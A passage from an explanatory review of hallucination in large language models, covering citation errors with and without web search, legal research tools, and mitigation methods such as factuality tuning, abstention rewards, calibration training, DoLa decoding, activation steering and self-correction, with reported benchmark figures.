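| Real source, claim unsupported | 47.2% | 46.2% | 45.4% | 22.6% |
| Real source, claim supported | 24.7% | 47.4% | 16.0% | 70.4% |

With search, GPT-5.2 gave far fewer false references, but nearly half of its claims still cited a real paper that didn't support them, almost the same share as without search. This error is arguably worse for readers, because they can identify an invented paper with one search but have to read a real one to discover that it doesn't support the claim.

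Opus cut these errors by half. It may have read its sources more carefully or chosen easier ones. Fan and colleagues note that Claude cited far more encyclopedic sources, while GPT more often retrieved research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the judge could open but the models could not open directly from the search results. A model that cites an encyclopedia page it has read will do better on this test than one that cites a paper after reading only its abstract, even if the paper is more useful.

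The judge makes mistakes. Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours labelling more than 120 claims from ten research answers, and they agreed on whether the source supported the claim 92.5% of the time. The judge's verdicts matched their joint verdict on 87.9% of claims, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. If most of the judge's mistakes were false alarms, Opus's true error rate with search could be nearer 20% than 30%. If most were missed errors, the true rate could be higher than measured. Ten answers are too few to tell which is the case.

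### Later turns and longer reasoning

In the three fields that require citations, hallucination rates tended to rise as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues think that models build on their own earlier mistakes, because the input for each new answer includes the whole conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later. In programming, the rate fell as follow-up questions narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

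Reasoning before answering can matter as much as search. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 without search had a hallucination rate of 46.4% with reasoning switched off and 25.7% at the highest setting, which is lower than either model's rate in law with search at its default setting. However, the rate was higher at the medium setting (33.5%) than at the low one (28.8%). Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every setting, and DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one. Longer reasoning also tended to produce longer answers with more claims and references, and so more opportunities for error.

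Both results on web search come from late-2025 models that their developers have since replaced. The distinction between a source that exists and a source that supports the claim will probably still be useful after the percentages are out of date.

### Search products for lawyers

A specialised product should avoid many of the problems of the open web, because the company that sells it can control its sources. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Hallucination-Free?*, the study from which HalluHard takes legal questions. They put about 200 questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which answer lawyers' questions using the companies' own collections of legal documents. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it described the law wrongly or cited a source that didn't support it.

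The legal research tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions. This was better than GPT-4 without retrieval, which supports the surveys' general claim that retrieval reduces errors. But the result contradicts some of the marketing. LexisNexis had advertised its linked legal citations as hallucination-free. That can be true in the narrow sense that every link leads to a real case, even if the sentence beside the link is wrong.

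Law also shows why a real and relevant source may not be enough. One tool presented the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions as current law, although the US Supreme Court had overruled the decision behind it in 2022. A search by similarity of meaning would rank the old decision highly because it discusses the right subject, but a lawyer would also check whether it had been overruled.

The questions included difficult cases and false premises, so lawyers might see a lower rate in everyday work. The percentages also can't be compared with HalluHard's, because Magesh and colleagues counted whole answers, while Fan and colleagues counted claims.

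### Does it still matter what a model remembers?

Tests of memory might seem pointless if search brings SimpleQA scores close to the maximum. Developers now train chatbots to search, so a closed-book test measures them without a tool they normally have. On this view, an error rate from AA-Omniscience or the FACTS closed-book test describes a situation most users can avoid. Haas and colleagues partly concede the point by limiting SimpleQA Verified to models without web access.

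HalluHard gives this view some support. Without search, GPT-5.2 hallucinated less than Opus, but with search it hallucinated more. Performance without search was therefore a poor predictor of performance with search, and skill at finding and reading sources seems to have mattered more. However, this comparison covers only two models, and citing papers from memory is a different ability from recalling facts.

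The opposing view is that a model writing a long report or program looks up only some of what it states, and takes the rest from memory. Suppose that a report contains 100 claims, and that the model is right on 95% of the claims it looks up and 80% of those it doesn't:

| Claims looked up | Errors from search | Errors from memory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.5 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 60 | 3 | 8 | 11 |
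| 90 | 4.5 | 2 | 6.5 |

If a model looks up 30 claims, a perfect search tool would remove fewer than two errors, while halving the error rate of the model's memory would remove seven. If it looks up 90, the better search tool would remove more errors than the better memory. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how many claims a model looks up in ordinary use. HalluHard can't be used to estimate that number because it instructs models to cite every factual claim, which encourages searching more strongly than ordinary use does.

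A model also needs some knowledge from memory to write a good query, recognise an overruled case and choose between pages that disagree. It must also detect when it needs to search, and another of Fan and colleagues' experiments suggests that this is hardest with obscure facts. They asked models 350 short questions about artworks and papers, and the models tended to decline when the item was invented but guess when it was real but little known. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure items appear in the training data often enough to encourage a guess but too rarely to make it accurate. A model that guesses in such cases may well not search either.

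Fan and colleagues expect better searching and more careful reading to reduce errors in detailed, cited answers. They are less hopeful about obscure facts, because new ones keep appearing. A more direct test of the two views would be to ask models for an ordinary long report, without requesting citations, and record for each claim whether the model had opened a page that contained it. Comparing the error rates of claims that were on an opened page and claims that were not would show how much of the remaining problem comes from the search and how much from what the model remembers.

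## Reducing errors by training, decoding and self-correction

Search gives a model facts that it lacks. Developers can also retrain the model, change how it picks its words or have it check a first draft. The surveys agree on the main methods but group them differently:

| Remedy | Tonmoy and colleagues | Alansari and Luqman | Lamba and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Prompt engineering | Retrieval | Data |
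| Self-correction | Prompt engineering | Reasoning | Inference |
| Further training on checked text | Model development | Training and adaptation | Data |

*A Comprehensive Survey of Hallucination Mitigation Techniques in Large Language Models* (Tonmoy, Zaman and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 32 techniques and groups them by whether they require changing the model. Alansari and Luqman classify new decoding methods as training, although these methods leave the trained model unchanged. Lamba and colleagues group techniques by the stage at which an error arises.

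None of these groupings separates remedies by whether they produce more correct answers, fewer answers or better warnings. Chaozhuo Li and colleagues complain more generally that surveys summarise remedies but overlook their limits.

### Training on factuality scores

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) describes a way to train a model to be more accurate without human labels:

1. The model writes several answers to each prompt, such as ten short biographies of the same person.
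2. A program scores each answer. One version uses FActScore, the share of an answer's claims that Wikipedia supports. The other needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, the model answers it 20 times, and the claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group.
3. In every pair of answers to the same prompt, the one with the higher score counts as better.
4. Training makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one.

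The last step, direct preference optimisation, minimises

loss = −ln σ( β ln[π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)] − β ln[π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)] )

where y₁ is the better answer and y₂ the worse one, π and π₀ are the probabilities that the model gives them now and gave them at the start, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from its starting point.

The table shows the average number of right and wrong claims per answer for Llama 2 7B. It includes two methods that need no retraining, DoLa and inference-time intervention.

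| Method | Biographies: right, wrong | Share right | Medical answers: right, wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.2, 5.2 | 70% | 11.8, 6.8 | 64% |
| DoLa | 13.4, 5.8 | 70% | 9.7, 4.4 | 69% |
| Inference-time intervention | 18.5, 5.8 | 76% | 11.0, 4.1 | 73% |
| Tuned on Wikipedia scores | 17.1, 2.0 | 90% | 12.5, 3.5 | 78% |
| Tuned on the model's own agreement | 11.3, 2.1 | 85% | 11.4, 4.8 | 70% |

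Tuning on scores from FActScore, which checks claims against Wikipedia, cut wrong claims by more than half in biographies and by about half in medical answers, and the number of correct claims rose in both. The same FActScore procedure was used for both training and testing, so the model may partly have learned to score well on FActScore. The gains were smaller for the chat version of Llama 2, which had already been trained on human feedback. Its share of correct claims rose from 75% to 83% in biographies and from 64% to 68% in medical answers. GPT-4 also judged about two-thirds of the tuned Llama 2 answers less conversational than the originals.

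The version without a reference text favours claims the model repeats, so it can't remove errors the model makes every time. It also produced slightly fewer correct claims than the starting model.

Later methods address weaknesses in the preference pairs. If the better answer is usually shorter, a model may learn to be brief instead of accurate. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) therefore uses only pairs of answers whose lengths differ by no more than about 10%. A better answer can also contain false sentences, which ordinary preference training would reinforce. *Mask-DPO* (2025) scores each sentence and trains only on the correct sentences in the better answer and the incorrect sentences in the worse one.

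### Training a model to say "I don't know"

R-tuning, which several surveys recommend, uses examples to teach a model to abstain. In the version that *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses for comparison, the model answers each training question 256 times. If none of the answers is right, the developer replaces the reference answer with "I don't know". The developer then fine-tunes the model on the whole training set.

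Their own method, TruthRL, uses reinforcement learning with a three-valued reward:

- +1 for a correct answer
- 0 for "I don't know"
- −1 for a wrong answer

The best policy is to answer when the probability of being right is above 50%, as in a test where a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses one point and no answer scores zero.

The model doesn't have to estimate p explicitly, because the training method samples a group of answers to the same question and reinforces those whose reward exceeds the group's average. "I don't know" scores above the average and becomes more likely if all the other answers are wrong, but scores below it and becomes less likely if most are right. Under a two-valued reward of +1 for correct and −1 for everything else, "I don't know" gets the same reward as a false answer, so the model never learns to prefer it to one.

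Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in several ways. These are averages over four sets of factual questions, without retrieval:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| R-tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Two-valued reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

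R-tuning and the three-valued reward led the model to decline about the same number of questions, but the model kept far more right answers with the reward, so the reward must have taught it to choose better which questions to decline. R-tuning also transferred badly to school mathematics, which was not part of the training. The original model could solve 83% of the problems, but the R-tuned model solved 2% and declined 91%. The model trained with the three-valued reward solved 85%.

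The three-valued reward produced 5.7 fewer right answers per hundred questions than the two-valued one, but also 42.8 fewer wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point, the three-valued reward therefore scores higher whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 0.13 points.

Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 for declining. With a reward of a, answering pays if p exceeds (1 + a)/2, so the thresholds are 25% and 75%. As one would expect, a higher reward for declining meant more refusals and fewer errors:

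| Reward for declining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that a neutral reward gives the best balance, but they judge this by a score that gives no points for declining to answer. If each refusal earned half a point, the model in the bottom row would come first, with 51.6 points to 49.2. Both the right training reward and the right scoring rule therefore depend on how much harm an error does.

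### Rewarding honest confidence

A developer can avoid fixing a threshold by training the model to state how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model reason, answer and then give a confidence, q, between 0 and 1. The reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The squared term is the Brier score, long used to grade weather forecasts. A correct answer given with full confidence earns 1, a wrong one with full confidence loses 1, and a wrong one with zero confidence scores 0.

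Suppose that an answer has a probability p of being right. The expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The reward's slope with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the reward is highest when q = p, which means honest confidence is optimal. At q = p the reward is p², which grows with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

The second result is not obvious, because a model could be perfectly calibrated while giving deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence. Under this reward, such an answer earns 0, less than the p² an honest attempt earns on average. Some other scoring rules would favor deliberate errors. If the Brier term were replaced by the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being correct would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberate error.

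Damani and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on questions that came with paragraphs of text, from which they had sometimes removed the relevant ones:

| Training | Trained task: accuracy | Calibration error | Six other tasks: accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

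The added term barely reduced accuracy. It nearly eliminated the calibration error on the trained task, but the error on other tasks was still 0.21, which is too high for a user to take the stated percentages literally. A separate classifier trained to predict the first model's mistakes was almost as well calibrated, with errors of 0.07 on the trained task and 0.24 on others, but it requires running a second large model and was worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

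The calibrated model gives about as many false answers on the trained task as the model rewarded for correctness alone, but it attaches lower confidence to them. This helps only if the reader or some software acts on the confidence score. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same combination of correctness and Brier score.

### Contrasting layers

*DoLa* (2023) changes how a trained model picks its next token. Researchers can convert the activations at any layer into provisional token probabilities, and DoLa favors the tokens whose probability grows most between an early layer and the final one. The idea is that factual knowledge emerges in the later layers, so these tokens are the most likely to be true.

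At each step, the software finds the early layer whose probabilities differ most from the final ones. It then scores each reasonably likely token by

ln( final probability / early probability )

Suppose an early layer gives "2001" a probability of 30% and "1998" a probability of 10%, and the final layer gives them 40% and 35%. Ordinary decoding favours "2001", but DoLa favours "1998" because its probability rose by a factor of 3.5 between the two layers, compared with 1.3 for "2001".

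DoLa needs no training and adds little delay. Alansari and Luqman report a gain of 12% to 17% on TruthfulQA. But the original tests used the first generation of Llama models, and Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, found little benefit in other models. They tested ten models on the version of TruthfulQA with one correct option, choosing the best settings for each model, which should have favoured DoLa. Accuracy rose for Llama 1 7B (from 26% to 32%) and Pythia 6.9B (from 23% to 26%), stayed the same for five models and fell for three, most of all for Qwen 2 72B (from 44% to 39%).

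They also found that the original scoring mistakenly treated DoLa's scores as probabilities without rescaling them to sum to 1, which can favour options of a certain length. Correcting this cut Llama 1's gain on another TruthfulQA measure from 0.23 to 0.11.

Da Silva and colleagues think DoLa's premise is wrong. In the models they examined, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers started to rise at the same layer, so an early layer contains nothing useful to subtract. Their evidence comes from multiple-choice tests. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, which tested long answers, DoLa raised the share of correct claims in Llama 1's biographies from 57% to 75% but lowered it in its medical answers from 63% to 58%.

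### Steering the activations

Inference-time intervention shifts a model's activations along a truth direction, of the kind that probes find, while the model writes. Lamba and colleagues list a gain of 32.6 points on TruthfulQA for this kind of activation control. They say it takes little computation but involves a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness.

The gains were smaller in the factuality-tuning experiments, which used FActScore labels to find the direction. The share of correct claims rose by 6 to 10 points in three of four cases and hardly changed in the fourth, Llama 1's medical answers. These results suggest that the larger TruthfulQA figure is a poor guide to the gains in ordinary long answers, though they don't refute it, because the questions and scoring differ.

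Research on similar methods explains why results vary. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) used seven kinds of prompt to find directions for pushing activations towards various behaviours. All seven worked on average but often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual examples. Steering worked best when the differences between positive and negative examples all pointed in roughly the same direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that strong pushes degrade the text and that a direction may stop working when the prompt changes. If truth has no single direction, as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue, steering along one should be unreliable.

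### When self-correction works

Alansari and Luqman describe chain-of-verification, in which the model turns the statements in its draft into questions, answers them and revises the draft. In the simplest version, the model does all the checking in one prompt. In the version with the best reported results, it answers each question in a separate prompt and then compares the answers with the draft.

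Separate prompts should help because the model can't copy the draft. But the method depends on the model correctly answering a direct question about a fact it got wrong in a longer text. Kim and colleagues' "semantic illusions" are errors of this kind. If the model has learned the wrong year for Google's founding, the check will probably confirm that year.

In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a critical survey of self-correction methods, Kamoi and colleagues (2024) dispute the broader claims made for these methods. They conclude that earlier research had not shown models correcting themselves successfully using feedback they were prompted to generate, except in tasks unusually well suited to self-correction. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback, and models could also learn it through large-scale training.

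One problem they identify is the use of correct answers during the test. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and then reconsiders them all. If it corrects 10 wrong answers but spoils 10 right ones, its accuracy is still 70%. If the tester uses the answer key, which a real user wouldn't have, to stop the model whenever it is already right, its accuracy rises to 80%.

Another problem is that when the first prompt is vague and the correction prompt contains better instructions, the improvement may come from the instructions rather than the correction. Comparisons should also use equal computation, so a method that calls the model six times should be tested against other ways of using six calls. Wei and colleagues found that taking the most common of several answers improved accuracy and reduced hallucination without any training.

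The two sides disagree less than it seems, because "self-correction" covers different procedures. Alansari and Luqman contrast Self-Refine, in which one model writes, criticises and revises, with Reflexion, which adds an outside evaluation. A program that runs code and returns an error message gives the model new information, and so does a search that finds contrary evidence. Asking "Are you sure?" adds no new information, and in Saadat and Nemzer's test GPT-5.2 lost far more right answers than it gained when asked that question.

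Even useful feedback may bring modest gains. In a medical example listed by Lamba and colleagues, self-reflection reduced inconsistent answers from 8.69% to 7.38%. When a model's answers disagree and it has no new evidence, it may be safer for the model to abstain, as in Kalai and colleagues' safeguard, than to rewrite its answer.

### Do reasoning models make more false claims?

In April 2025, OpenAI's system card (a safety and performance report) for o3 and o4-mini showed that these reasoning models had made more errors than their predecessor o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people:

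| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

The last column is based on the assumption that the published figures are shares of all questions. All three models reason before answering, so reasoning alone can't explain the difference between them.

OpenAI said that o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes both more right and more wrong ones. The figures fit this. Out of every hundred questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1, giving 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. If a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost less than about 0.7, o3 would still score higher than o1. The explanation doesn't fit o4-mini, which was right less often than o1 and wrong three times as often. OpenAI attributed this to o4-mini's smaller size, since small models know less about the world.

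But GPT-5-mini, a later small model that still uses reasoning, gave far fewer wrong answers than o4-mini on SimpleQA, mainly because it declined to answer far more questions.

Experiments that change only the reward offer the best evidence about the cause. Without retrieval, Wei and colleagues' two-valued reward raised Llama's error rate from 53% to 63%, while their three-valued reward lowered it to 21%. Damani and colleagues compared two models that both reasoned before answering. On unfamiliar tasks, training for correctness alone worsened calibration, and adding the Brier term improved it.

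However, rewarding only correctness doesn't always increase errors. The two-valued reward lowered Llama's error rate from 54% to 48% when the model was given retrieved passages. The harm seems greatest when the model lacks the facts and has learned never to abstain. These experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and OpenAI hasn't published the rewards used to train o3 or GPT-5-mini, so the reward is a likely but unproven explanation for the PersonQA results.

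### Why the reported gains are hard to compare

Readers can't rank the remedies in Lamba and colleagues' table because it reports their results in different measures. For retrieval, it gives a gain of 10 points in exact matches. For model editing, which changes a stored fact directly, it gives a success rate of 0.986. For training on AI feedback, it gives the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the new answers (71%). For fact-checking, it gives a score for detecting errors, which doesn't measure a reduction in errors.

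Using the same benchmark isn't enough to make results comparable either. DoLa's gain on TruthfulQA depended on the model and on a detail of the calculation. Percentages can also miss a change in how much a model says. Tuning Llama 1 on agreement among its own outputs raised the share of correct claims in biographies from 57% to 78%, but the number of correct claims per biography fell from 13.8 to 10.6. An error rate can also fall without any gain in knowledge. The three-valued reward cut Llama's wrong answers by more than half, while its correct answers fell slightly, from 32.1% to 31.0%.

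### Do combinations work best?

Alansari and Luqman conclude that no single method is enough and that combinations are the most promising. This sounds plausible, since the methods address different causes, but few experiments compare a combination with each of its parts. Wei and colleagues' results allow such a comparison for retrieval and training. These are averages over the same four sets of questions:

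| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: right, wrong | Qwen 2.5 7B: right, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 32.1%, 53.1% | 22.7%, 61.4% |
| Retrieval only | 37.7%, 54.1% | 38.6%, 46.5% |
| R-tuning only | 19.9%, 33.5% | 9.8%, 11.3% |
| R-tuning and retrieval | 40.1%, 48.8% | 37.7%, 35.6% |
| Three-valued reward only | 31.0%, 20.5% | 18.6%, 12.9% |
| Three-valued reward and retrieval | 44.4%, 18.8% | 37.6%, 14.6% |

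With a penalty of 1 per error, combining the three-valued reward with retrieval beats either method alone on both models. The methods complement each other because retrieval mainly adds right answers and the reward mainly removes wrong ones.

R-tuning and retrieval combine less well. Adding retrieval to R-tuning raised Qwen's error rate from 11.3% to 35.6%, although it also produced many more right answers. The passages may have made the model more likely to guess, as Joren and colleagues found with Gemma. R-tuning alone would be better for someone who wants as few errors as possible.

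Methods that address the same problem can be redundant. Wei and colleagues added a bonus for declining questions that the model had failed in all 256 attempts. The bonus improved results with the two-valued reward but slightly worsened them with the three-valued one, which already taught the model when to decline. They suggest that the list of unknown questions, made before training, became outdated as the model learned.

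*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* tests DoLa on top of factuality tuning. The combination did better than tuning alone in three of four cases, but worse on Llama 2's biographies, where the share of correct claims fell from 90% to 87%. These results were not predictable from how each method performed separately. DoLa alone had made Llama 1's medical answers less accurate, but after factuality tuning it raised their share of correct claims from 71% to 77%.
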